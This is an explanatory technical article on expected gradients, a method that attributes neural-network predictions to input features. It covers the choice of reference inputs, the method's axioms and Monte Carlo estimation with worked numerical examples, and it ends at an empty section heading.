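# Expected gradients: feature attribution with references drawn from the training data

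## Why a gradient-based attribution needs a reference input

Expected gradients is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. It gives each input feature (such as a pixel, a word or a blood test result) a number, called its attribution, that measures how much the feature raised or lowered the output. Gabriel Erion and four colleagues proposed it in 2019 to fix an older method, integrated gradients, which compares the input with a single reference input that represents "no information". Expected gradients uses many reference inputs, usually training examples, and averages the results.

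Both methods need a differentiable model, meaning one whose output has a slope, or gradient, with respect to each feature. Neural networks have gradients almost everywhere, and the software that trains them already computes gradients, so gradient-based explanations are easy to obtain. The reason they also need a second input for comparison is less obvious.

### Where the plain gradient fails

Attribution is easy in a linear model. The prediction is the sum of a constant, the intercept, and the products of each feature and its fixed coefficient, so these products can serve as the attributions. A deep network has no such coefficients. Its first-layer weights cover only the first of many steps, and its later weights act on quantities that people can't interpret. The nearest substitute is to multiply each feature's value by the gradient at the input, which equals the coefficient in a linear model.

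*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog by the inventors of integrated gradients, uses a photograph of a fireboat as its test case. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories gave the label "fireboat" a score of 0.999961 out of 1. The products of gradient and pixel value summed to 0.000046 over the whole image, about 1/22,000 of the score. They also highlighted pixels below a bridge, though those pixels had no apparent connection with the boat.

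The network classified the photograph correctly and with high confidence, and that confidence is why the gradient fails as an attribution. Suppose the photograph is dimmed in steps down to black, and let α be the fraction of brightness left. As α increases from 0, the score rises steeply at first, then flattens once α passes 0.2. At the original photograph, where α = 1, small changes to the pixels hardly move the score, so the gradient is close to zero, although the score clearly depends on the pixels. A flat region like this, where a feature matters but its gradient is near zero, is called saturation.

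Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises with slope 1 from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the input value gives an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0. This must be wrong, because x is the only feature and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require a property they call sensitivity: if two inputs differ in only one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.

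The objection to the gradient already relies on a second input, x = 0, because without it there is no change in output to explain. Unofficial Google Data Science adds that the simpler schemes also use a second input, but leave it unstated. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value compares the input with one that has no features. The plain gradient compares the input with a slightly perturbed copy of itself, which lies on the same flat region of the function.

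### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients makes the comparison explicit. The user picks a reference input x′ (many papers call it the baseline), and the method adds up gradients along the straight line from x′ to the actual input x. For a model F and feature i, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

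The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is an interpolation point, the input a fraction α of the way from reference to input. With a black reference image, it is the dimmed photograph from before. The integral runs over a range of length 1, so it equals the average slope for feature i along the line, including the steep part that the plain gradient misses. The factor in front, x_i − x′_i, is the change in feature i from reference to input. In the one-variable example, with reference 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in output.

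Computers approximate the integral with an average over equally spaced points. In the example, five points give 0.8 and 21 points give 0.95. On real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear machine-translation network.

That the attribution matched the change in output was no accident of the example. Write g(α) for the model's output at the interpolation point α, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of the distance each one travels times the model's slope for it:

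$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating a slope recovers the total change, so integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')$$

The attributions sum to the prediction for the input minus the prediction for the reference x′, a property called completeness. It holds for any choice of x′, provided the model is continuous and has integrable gradients almost everywhere, which covers the usual building blocks of neural networks. Completeness implies sensitivity, since if the input and the reference differ in only one feature, that feature receives the whole difference in output. It also lets users check the numerical approximation. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in output, the approximation needs more points along the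 line between the reference and the input.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, reverse the derivation. They start from the total change along a path between the two inputs, split it into one term per feature, and take each term as that feature's attribution. This makes it clear that any smooth path would satisfy completeness and that different paths can split the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the simplest path, and because they proved it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two interchangeable features with equal values.

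### What the inventors advise about the reference

Completeness does not determine which x′ to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the model's score is near zero. The attributions then sum to roughly F(x), so one can read them as shares of the prediction itself and ignore the reference. For object recognition, they use an all-black image. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network, with a vector of zeros.

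They acknowledge that a near-zero score is not enough. An image of a microscope can be altered almost invisibly so that the network scores it zero for "elephant", and attributions computed against that image would partly reflect the alteration. So they also want the reference to show a complete absence of signal. They consider both a black image and an image of pure noise to do this, though black tends to give cleaner pictures of edges. The zero embedding is a more unusual choice because it corresponds to no valid text. They argue that training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words, so zero is the limit these vectors approach as words become less important.

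The choice of reference can reverse the attributions, even in a model with two features whose output is the smaller of the two, min(x₁, x₂). Sundararajan and colleagues take the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, and because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line between them, x₁ gets an attribution of 1 and x₂ gets 0. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, the model's output there is also 0, so this reference passes the score test too, and the total to explain is still 1. But x₁ now has the same value in the reference and the input, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.

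### A feature equal to its reference value gets zero

The swap comes from the factor x_i − x′_i. When a feature has the same value in the input and the reference, this factor is zero and so is the attribution, however steep the model's slope for that feature. The factor comes from the chain rule. Dropping it would break completeness, and the one-variable example would yield 0.5 instead of 1.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives two examples of the harm a poorly chosen reference can do. In the first, a model trained on health records has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. It predicts high risk for a hypothetical patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal. A user then runs integrated gradients with the common default reference, a vector of zeros. The method multiplies by the difference between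 the input and the reference, which for blood sugar is 0 − 0 = 0, so blood sugar gets zero attribution even though its value is fatal.

A defender could answer that the all-zero patient breaks the inventors' own rule that a reference should score near zero, because a model that has learned the danger of low blood sugar may well predict high risk for that patient too. The black image in the second example meets the rule, since it contains no object and scores near zero, but using it as the reference always gives black pixels zero attribution. In the maps that Sturmfels and colleagues computed for a network that correctly recognised a killer whale, the black parts of the whale were not highlighted. A reference of another colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

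An all-zero reference can also cause problems in tabular data. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, point out that when a feature is coded 1 for presence and 0 for absence, a zero reference rules out any contribution from absence. They also note that the all-zero vector is the average case if the features have been standardised to mean zero. An all-zero reference can therefore represent an average patient in one project and an impossible patient in another. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, ask that a feature's attribution not depend on its zero point or units, with temperature as their example. Integrated gradients can meet that demand if the reference is converted along with the data, but not if the user enters 0 for both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because 0 °C is the freezing point of water and 0 °F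 is about −18 °C.

The zeros can dominate a map. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are black. Critics of attribution methods had reported that integrated gradients produced almost the same map on MNIST after they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, with a rank correlation near 1 between the two maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced this to the black pixels, which get zero attribution from both networks, and to the critics' use of absolute values. Over the non-black pixels alone, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and they attribute the remaining correlation to the factor x_i − x′_i, which does not depend on the weights. This is a convincing reply to the critics, but it also means that on such images the reference determines most of the map regardless of the network's weights.

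### When zero is the right answer

Sundararajan and colleagues knew that a feature at its reference value gets no attribution, and they defend this. They argue that people blame an outcome on a cause by comparing it with what would have happened without the cause. The reference represents that absence, so a feature at its reference value counts as absent and should get no credit for the prediction.

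The defence holds only if the reference value means that the feature is absent and that absence is not itself evidence for the prediction. A text model that recognises a question about dates by the word "when" nearly meets both conditions, since the empty positions around the word contribute nothing. Handwritten digits meet the first condition, because black means "no ink", but they can fail the second. A 4 often differs from a 9 by a gap at the top, and that gap consists of black pixels.

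In medicine, the second condition can fail outright. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of oesophageal manometry, a recording of pressure along the gullet, where disease can show as the absence of the normal pressure pattern. Similarly, a collapsed lung can show on a chest X-ray as a missing lung boundary. In the manometry recording, low values are the sign of disease, and a reference of zeros matches them, so x_i − x′_i vanishes where it should be largest. This can happen even when the model gives the reference a near-zero score for the disease, so Geiger and colleagues want the reference to also be a clinically plausible healthy state.

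Integrated gradients explains the difference between two predictions, so if the patient and the reference both have a blood sugar of 0, it correctly attributes none of that difference to blood sugar. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues roughly along these lines, counting an explicit reference as a possible advantage because it "states the question being asked". That is fair, but the doctor asked why this patient is at risk, without asking for a comparison with another patient whose blood sugar is 0.

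A more sensible constant does not remove the difficulty. The same work applies integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, with the mean state as reference, and finds that all three variables show little importance around the centre of the system's trajectories. Similarly, if the reference is an average patient, every measurement that happens to be average gets zero attribution, even one whose normal value lowered the predicted risk. There is no blood sugar level that means "not measured" and no colour that means "no pixel". Expected gradients, which averages over many references, is one way to deal with the lack of a single input that means "no information".

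## How expected gradients is defined

Expected gradients averages over references drawn from a probability distribution over inputs, called the reference distribution D. By default, D weights every training example equally, but the formula works with any other distribution.

### From one reference to many

Suppose the training set has n examples, x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ⁿ⁾. Running integrated gradients once against each of them gives feature i a total of n attributions, and expected gradients is their average:

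$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, x^{(j)}\big)$$

D can also be continuous, with a density p_D that is higher where references are more likely. The sum then becomes an integral, and each reference counts in proportion to its density. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, start from this form and insert the formula for integrated gradients:

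$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \left( (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \right) p_D(x')\,dx'$$

The inner integral is again an average slope, which is the slope one would expect at a fraction α picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The outer integral is already an average over references. Since α and x′ are independent of each other, the two averages combine into one:

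$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[ (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for expected value, the average over random draws, which gives the method its name. Each draw consists of a reference from D and a random point on the straight line from that reference to the input. The value of the draw is the model's slope for feature i at that point, multiplied by the change in the feature from reference to input. Each draw requires computing only one gradient, so a program can estimate the average by random sampling.

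The factor x_i − x′_i must stay inside the average because it changes from one reference to the next. With a single reference, it is constant and can be moved outside the integral. The version that Erion, Janizek, Sturmfels and their co-authors published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 omits the factor from the integrated gradients formula in its Results section but includes it in its Methods section. Attributions computed with the Results formula do not satisfy completeness.

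The factor is this simple because each feature moves at a constant rate along a straight line. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) replaces the line with a path that follows causal relations between features. The rate varies along such a path, and the program has to estimate it numerically.

When D is the training set, the attributions show which features make this output differ, on average, from the outputs at the other data points. If the references come from a subgroup, the comparison is with the outputs for that subgroup instead.

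When references are drawn from the training set, blood sugar can get credit for the predicted risk of the patient whose value is 0, because the other patients have higher values and x_i − x′_i is non-zero for every one of them. Black pixels can likewise get credit from any reference that is not black at that position. In the digit maps of Erion and colleagues, expected gradients can highlight the empty middle of a 0 and the gap at the top of a 4, which integrated gradients with a black reference leaves out.

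*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) measured this effect with a related pair of attribution methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The network classified 75.56% of the test images correctly. With one all-black reference, dark pixels received little of the attribution, although they were common. With 1,000 random training images as references, dark pixels received a large share. Averaging over references therefore removes the forced zeros. It is harder to establish whether the new values are right, because nobody knows the correct attributions for a photograph.

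### A worked example

Suppose a model multiplies its two features, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. Its output for the input (2, 0) is 0. Let D put equal weight on the four references (0, 0), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 3).

The model's slope for x₁ is x₂, and its slope for x₂ is x₁. Both features change at a constant rate along the line, so each average slope is halfway between its start and end values. From the reference (1, 3), x₂ falls from 3 to 0, so the average slope for x₁ is 1.5. Since x₁ rises by 1, its attribution is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The average slope for x₂ is also 1.5, because x₁ rises from 1 to 2. Since x₂ falls by 3, its attribution is −3 × 1.5 = −4.5. The two attributions sum to −3, which is the output at the input (0) minus the output at the reference (3).

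| Reference | Output at reference | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −3 |
| Average of the four rows (expected gradients) | 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Mean reference (1, 1.5) on its own | 1.5 | 0.75 | −2.25 | −1.5 |

Integrated gradients with the all-zero reference gives attributions of (0, 0), even though the product is 0 because x₂ = 0. Expected gradients gives x₂ an attribution of −2.5, because a value of 0 is low compared with the references and lowers the output.

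The attribution of 0.5 for x₁ is less intuitive, because changing x₁ at the input itself, where x₂ is 0, has no effect on the output. The attribution comes from points further back along the lines, where x₂ is still positive and increasing x₁ raises the product. A positive attribution is a feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the others, so it does not imply that lowering the feature would lower this prediction.

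### Why the average input is not enough

Averaging the references first and running integrated gradients once would be cheaper. The last row of the table has the result, (0.75, −2.25), which differs from expected gradients for both features. For a product model, the attribution of x₁ against a reference (r₁, r₂) is

$$\frac{(x_1 - r_1)(x_2 + r_2)}{2} = \frac{x_1x_2 + x_1r_2 - x_2r_1 - r_1r_2}{2}$$

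Averaging the references before or after computing the terms changes only the last term, which contains the product r₁r₂. The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Over the four references, r₁r₂ averages 2, while the averages of r₁ and r₂ multiply to 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The difference of 0.5 is the covariance of the two features, a measure of how much they vary together. Averaging over the references lowers the attributions of x₁ and x₂ by half this amount, 0.25 each, compared with using the mean reference, which doesn't account for the covariance.

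Curvature in a single feature has a similar effect. Suppose risk is ((x − 100)/20)², where x is blood sugar, so it is lowest at 100 and rises on both sides. Three reference patients have values of 80, 100 and 120, so their risks are 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 2/3. For a patient at 100, an average-patient reference always gives blood sugar zero, because the mean is also 100. Expected gradients gives it 0 − 2/3, or about −0.67, because a normal value lowers the risk compared with the reference patients' average.

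In a linear model the two calculations agree. The slope for feature i is its coefficient w_i everywhere, so the attribution against one reference is w_i(x_i − x′_i), and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where μ_i is the mean of feature i over D. For linear models, then, expected gradients is integrated gradients with the mean as its reference, and a feature at its mean still gets zero. The dependence on the reference also remains in full. With a coefficient of 2 and a value of 5, the attribution is 4 if the mean is 3, but −2 if the mean is 6. The same model and the same patient can therefore yield opposite signs at two hospitals that each use their own patients as references. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises this worry directly: users who no longer have to choose x′ have to choose D, which may only postpone the problem.

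*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) reports that DeepSHAP, an attribution method for deep networks, originally used the mean input as its only reference. It proves that the correct procedure for Shapley values is instead to compute attributions for each reference and then average them.

### Testing the axioms

Much of the case for integrated gradients rests on axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have. Erion and colleagues argue that expected gradients satisfies five of them because it is a straight-line method like integrated gradients. Strictly speaking, it averages many straight-line methods, each with its own starting point, so the axioms need checking again. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, checked them for references drawn from any distribution. They found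 that implementation invariance, dummy and linearity hold unchanged, but completeness and symmetry need rewording because the original versions refer to a single reference.

**Implementation invariance** requires equal attributions for two networks that give equal outputs on every possible input, even if their weights differ. Equal functions have equal gradients, and expected gradients uses nothing else from the model, so it satisfies the axiom when both networks use the same D. Sundararajan and colleagues stressed this axiom because some rival methods fail it. DeepLIFT, for instance, passes differences in output back through the layers, so its result can depend on how the network is built. Two networks that agree only on the training data can still get different attributions from expected gradients, because they can differ at the interpolation points.

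**Dummy**, which Erion and colleagues list as "sensitivity", requires a zero attribution for any feature that the model ignores. Expected gradients satisfies this axiom because the slope for such a feature is zero everywhere, so every term in the average is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi found that some versions of the Shapley value violate it by crediting features the model never uses. *Causal Integrated Gradients* deliberately gives up the axiom and credits a feature outside the model if it causally influences one inside. That may suit someone studying the disease, but someone auditing the model will usually want such a feature to get zero attribution.

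**Linearity** means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, aF₁ + bF₂, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of theirs. Expected gradients has this property because the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, and averaging preserves sums. For example, averaging two networks' risk scores also averages their attributions, provided that both use the same references. The property no longer holds after a non-linear step, such as converting the averaged score into a probability.

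**Completeness** holds against the mean prediction. For each reference, integrated gradients sums to F(x) − F(x′), and averaging both sides over D gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big]$$

In the worked example, the attributions sum to 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, which equals the output (0) minus the mean prediction (2). *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the same identity for random references. Erion and colleagues elsewhere describe completeness more loosely, as attributions that sum to the output itself. This is true only if the mean prediction is zero, and in the example it would make the total 0 instead of −2.

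How much this matters depends on the model. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 equally common categories typically gives each category an average probability near 0.001, so the attributions sum to nearly the score itself. A model that predicts a common disease may have a mean prediction of 0.3, in which case the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.3 sum to zero, even if the individual values are large.

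The mean prediction can also be the wrong point of comparison. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) covers banks' forecasts for stress tests and credit losses, where an analyst wants to know why a second run differs from the first. If D contains only the first run's input, expected gradients becomes a random-sampling version of integrated gradients and explains that difference. With a broader D, it instead explains the gap between the second run and an average reference forecast.

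**Symmetry** is the only claim that fails as Erion and colleagues state it. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the model's output. Under the paper's version of the axiom, symmetric features get equal attributions whenever their input values are equal. Take f = x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 1). If x₁ has a mean of 0 over the references and x₂ a mean of 0.5, the linear formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 for x₁ and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for x₂. The attributions differ even though the features are symmetric and have the same value.

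The original axiom, from Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids this by requiring equal attributions only if the two features also have equal values in the reference. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) and Wang and colleagues include the same condition. Erion and colleagues argue that an average of symmetric functions is symmetric, but the two features have unequal values in most training examples, and integrated gradients doesn't guarantee equal attributions for those references.

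Lundstrom and colleagues replace the condition with exchangeability, which means that swapping the two features in every reference leaves D unchanged. Their proof uses the model's symmetry, which makes its slope for one feature at any point equal to its slope for the other at the swapped point. Since the swap also leaves D unchanged, the average over references is the same for both features.

Weaker conditions do not guarantee equal attributions. Equal means are enough for f = x₁ + x₂, but not for f = x₁² + x₂². If x₁ is 0 in every reference and x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, both means are 0, but at the input (1, 1) the features get attributions of 1 and 0. Even when the two features have identical distributions, their attributions can differ if a third feature is correlated with only one of them. For example, suppose f = (x₁ + x₂)x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1), and each feature is −1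 or 1 with equal probability in the references. If x₁ always equals x₃ while x₂ is independent of both, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 0.5.

Few pairs of features in real data are exchangeable, so the corrected axiom rarely applies, and users can't read unequal attributions as evidence that the model weighs two features differently. The unequal attributions in the sum model aren't wrong, because a value of 1 is further from typical for x₁ than for x₂, so x₁ accounts for more of the difference from the references.

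The method's attributions also don't depend on a feature's units or zero point. This property is not among the five listed, but it is a better argument for the method than they are. Lundstrom and colleagues confirm that it still holds with a distribution of references. Training examples go through the same conversion as the input, which prevents the Celsius and Fahrenheit mistake.

The axioms don't help to choose D, because they hold for every distribution, with symmetry in its corrected form. Path methods add up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Sundararajan and colleagues had not proved their claim that, for a single reference, only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The theorem behind the claim comes from economics and concerns dividing costs that never fall as demand rises, whereas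 a network's output can fall as a feature rises. The theorem also covers only paths along which no feature reverses direction, although other paths can satisfy the same axioms. The result can be repaired by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never decreases on the way from the reference to the input.

### What a zero attribution can mean

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* takes a score close to zero as a sign that the feature did not influence the output. The Dummy axiom guarantees only that a feature without influence gets zero, and a feature that strongly influences the output can get zero too.

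This happens if the feature has the same value in the input and in every reference. For example, a corner pixel may be black in all the digits, or a user may compare an 80-year-old patient only with other 80-year-olds. Age may strongly affect the model's prediction for all of these patients, but it cannot explain why one patient's prediction differs from the others'.

Positive and negative contributions can also cancel. Take f(x) = x with the input 1 and the references 0 and 2. Integrated gradients gives an attribution of 1 with the first reference and −1 with the second. Both are non-zero, as the sensitivity axiom requires, but expected gradients averages them to 0, even though x is the only feature and the model's output at 1 differs from its output at either reference. Lundstrom and colleagues can keep a version of the axiom for expected gradients only by adding the condition that the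 mean prediction over the references differs from f(x), and here both equal 1. Their version also assumes that the references differ from the input in just one feature, which is almost never true of training examples.

Saturation can also recur when the input and all the references lie in the same flat region. The earlier one-variable example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), is flat above 1, so for the input 2 and the references 3 and 4, the slope is 0 everywhere on both paths. The attribution is 0 even though the output would drop if x fell below 1. The attribution would be nonzero if D also contained a reference at 0.

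In a passage on models that use few features, Erion and colleagues make the more careful claim that a feature with a zero attribution is much less likely to affect predictions than one with a small gradient. A user can check a single prediction for cancellation by looking at the attribution for each reference before averaging. In the example with references 0 and 2, these attributions are 1 and −1, whereas a feature that the model ignores gets 0 from both.

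## Estimating expected gradients by random sampling

Computing expected gradients exactly is rarely practical. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so running integrated gradients against each one with 50 points per line would take 3 million gradients to explain a single digit. Erion and colleagues instead estimate the average from one or two hundred random draws.

### The algorithm

To explain the prediction for an input x, a program follows these steps:

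1. Draw a reference x′ at random from D.
2. Draw a number α at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
3. Compute the gradient of the model's output at the interpolation point x′ + α(x − x′).
4. For each feature i, multiply its slope by the change x_i − x′_i.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are k results per feature, and average them.

As a formula, with x′⁽ʲ⁾ and α⁽ʲ⁾ for the j-th draw, the estimate is

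$$\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(x_i - x'^{(j)}_i\big)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'^{(j)} + \alpha^{(j)}(x - x'^{(j)})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the earlier product model, f = x₁x₂, and the input (2, 0), the first draw might be the reference (1, 3) with α = 0.25. At the interpolation point, (1.25, 2.25), the slope is 2.25 for x₁ and 1.25 for x₂. Multiplying these slopes by the changes of 1 and −3 gives 2.25 and −3.75. The exact attributions are 0.5 and −2.5, so this one draw is far off. However, the estimate is unbiased for any k, even k = 1, so over many runs it averages to the exact attribution.

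One gradient calculation gives the slopes for all features, so an image with 100,000 pixels needs no more gradients per draw than a table with ten columns. A model with several outputs needs a separate gradient for each output the user wants to explain.

### Why each reference gets only one point

A calculation of the random error shows why it is efficient to draw a new reference for every gradient, even though integrated gradients needs dozens of points on a single line.

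Let Z be the result of one draw for feature i. Z varies because the references differ and because the slope changes along each line. For a fixed reference, the average of Z over α is the integrated gradients attribution for that reference. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, then splits the variance of Z in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\big]}_{V_{\text{ref}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\alpha}(Z \mid x')\big]}_{V_{\text{path}}}$$

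V_ref measures how much the integrated gradients attributions differ between references. V_path measures how much the draws from one line differ, averaged over all lines. With k independent draws, the variance of the estimate is (V_ref + V_path)/k.

Now suppose that the program spends the same k gradients on fewer references, with m random points on each line. It still has k points, but only k/m references, so the variance becomes

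$$\frac{V_{\text{ref}}}{k/m} + \frac{V_{\text{path}}}{k} = \frac{m\,V_{\text{ref}} + V_{\text{path}}}{k}$$

This is smallest at m = 1 for any model, unless V_ref is zero, in which case m makes no difference. A second gradient on the same line adds information only about that line, while a gradient on a new line also adds information about how references differ.

For x₁ in the product example, the integrated gradients attributions for the four references are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so V_ref is 0.375. Draws from the first two references are always 0. Those from (1, 1) range from 0 to 1, with a variance of 1/12, and those from (1, 3) range from 0 to 3, with a variance of 9/12. V_path is the average of these four variances, 0.208.

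With 200 single draws, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is √(0.583/200), or about 0.054. With 10 references and 20 random points on each line, which also takes 200 gradients, it is about 0.20, roughly what 15 single draws would give. Spacing the 20 points evenly lowers it only to about 0.19, because this removes most of V_path but leaves V_ref unchanged.

The argument changes when D is small enough to use in full. With only four references, a program can run integrated gradients on each and remove V_ref completely. For larger sets, drawing without replacement removes part of V_ref, since no reference can come up twice. Drawing k of the n references this way multiplies V_ref by (n − k)/(n − 1), which is about 0.8 for 200 references out of 1,000.

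### How many draws are enough

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of k, so halving it requires four times as many gradients. In the product example, reducing it from 0.054 to 0.027 would require 800 gradients.

Erion and colleagues tested convergence on a synthetic dataset of 1,000 samples with 60 features, some in groups of three that were almost perfectly correlated. They computed attributions for every sample using all 1,000 samples as references, then measured the mean absolute difference between these and attributions based on fewer references. They judged the attributions well converged at 100 to 200 references and used 200 in their benchmarks.

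That result may be too optimistic for other models. The label in this dataset is a linear function of the features, so a network that has learned it well has nearly constant slopes and a V_path close to zero. A mean over all features and samples can also hide large errors in a few of them.

Even a linear model's attributions have sampling error when they are estimated from random references. If feature i has coefficient w_i and standard deviation σ_i over the references, the standard error is |w_i|σ_i/√k. At k = 200, this is about 7% of the attribution for a patient whose value is one standard deviation from the mean. The error is just as large for patients closer to the mean, whose attributions are smaller. If the value is only 0.05 standard deviations from the mean, about a quarter of runs will give the attribution the wrong sign. Linear models don't need sampling, but small attributions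 in any network can get the wrong sign in the same way.

For image networks, V_path can be much larger. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 maps and 200 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 on ImageNet and found that expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of samples. The paper describes it as subjective whether avoiding the forced zeros justifies the slower convergence.

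Saturation helps to explain the slower convergence. Suppose that one feature's contribution, c, builds up steadily within a fifth of the line and that the slope is zero elsewhere. A random point lands on the steep part one time in five, giving a draw of 5c; otherwise the draw is 0. The variance is 4c², so 200 draws give a standard error of about 14% of c, and differences between references add to it. If 200 points were evenly spaced on one line instead, 39 to 41 of them would fall on the steep part, and the error would be at most 2.5%.

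Sampling error also means that two runs with different random seeds give different attributions. The typical difference is √2 times the standard error, or about 0.076 for x₁ in the product example with 200 draws. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible but no more accurate. It is more useful to repeat the calculation with several seeds and see which attributions, signs and rankings change. The draws from every run can still be used, because averaging five runs of 200 draws each gives an estimate based on 1,000 draws.

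A comparison of two patients should use the same references and the same values of α for both. Part of the sampling error is then common to both and cancels in the difference between their attributions. In a linear model, all of the sampling error cancels.

Maps that show absolute values need extra care because random errors don't average out without their signs. If a feature's true attribution is zero because positive and negative contributions cancel, its estimate will still have an absolute value of about 0.8 standard errors on average. A feature the model ignores doesn't have this problem, since each of its draws is exactly zero.

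### What the completeness gap can detect

Completeness offers a check on the estimate as a whole. A program can compute how far the estimated attributions are from the total they should add up to,

$$\text{gap} = \sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) - \Big(F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big]\Big)$$

and increase k if the gap is large. The mean prediction needs no gradients, and a user who explains many inputs has to compute it only once.

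It is less clear what counts as a large gap. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the gap with the size of the output, as a rule of thumb for integrated gradients. This works when the output is far from zero, but in the product example the output is 0, so any gap would look infinitely large. Comparing the gap with the difference between the prediction and the mean prediction has a similar weakness when a patient's predicted risk is close to average.

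The random variation in the sum is a better yardstick for the gap. Adding up the feature contributions from each draw gives one total per draw, and the spread of the k totals shows how large a gap to expect by chance. A gap several times larger than that usually indicates a mistake in the code, such as leaving out the factor x_i − x′_i or computing the mean prediction from a different set of references.

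A small gap is weak evidence that the individual attributions are right, because errors in different features can cancel. Suppose a program makes only two draws in the product example, with references (0, 0) and (2, 2). The first contributes 0 to both features. The second contributes 0 to x₁ and −4 to x₂, wherever the point falls on the line. Averaging them gives estimates of 0 and −2, which sum to the correct total of −2. The gap is zero, but both attributions are off by 0.5, and x₁ appears to have had no influence.

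To judge a single attribution, one needs its own standard error, which the draws already provide. If z₁ to z_k are the k results for feature i and z̄ is their average, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(z_j - \bar z)^2}$$

The formula assumes independent draws. With several points per reference, the program must average the points on each line and treat each average as one result. Otherwise, the 10 references with 20 points each would appear to have a standard error of about 0.054 when the real one is 0.20.

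Rare steep regions can also make this formula inaccurate. If a feature's whole effect falls within 1% of the line, there is a 13% chance that 200 random draws all miss it, in which case both the estimate and its standard error are zero.

### What SHAP and Captum compute

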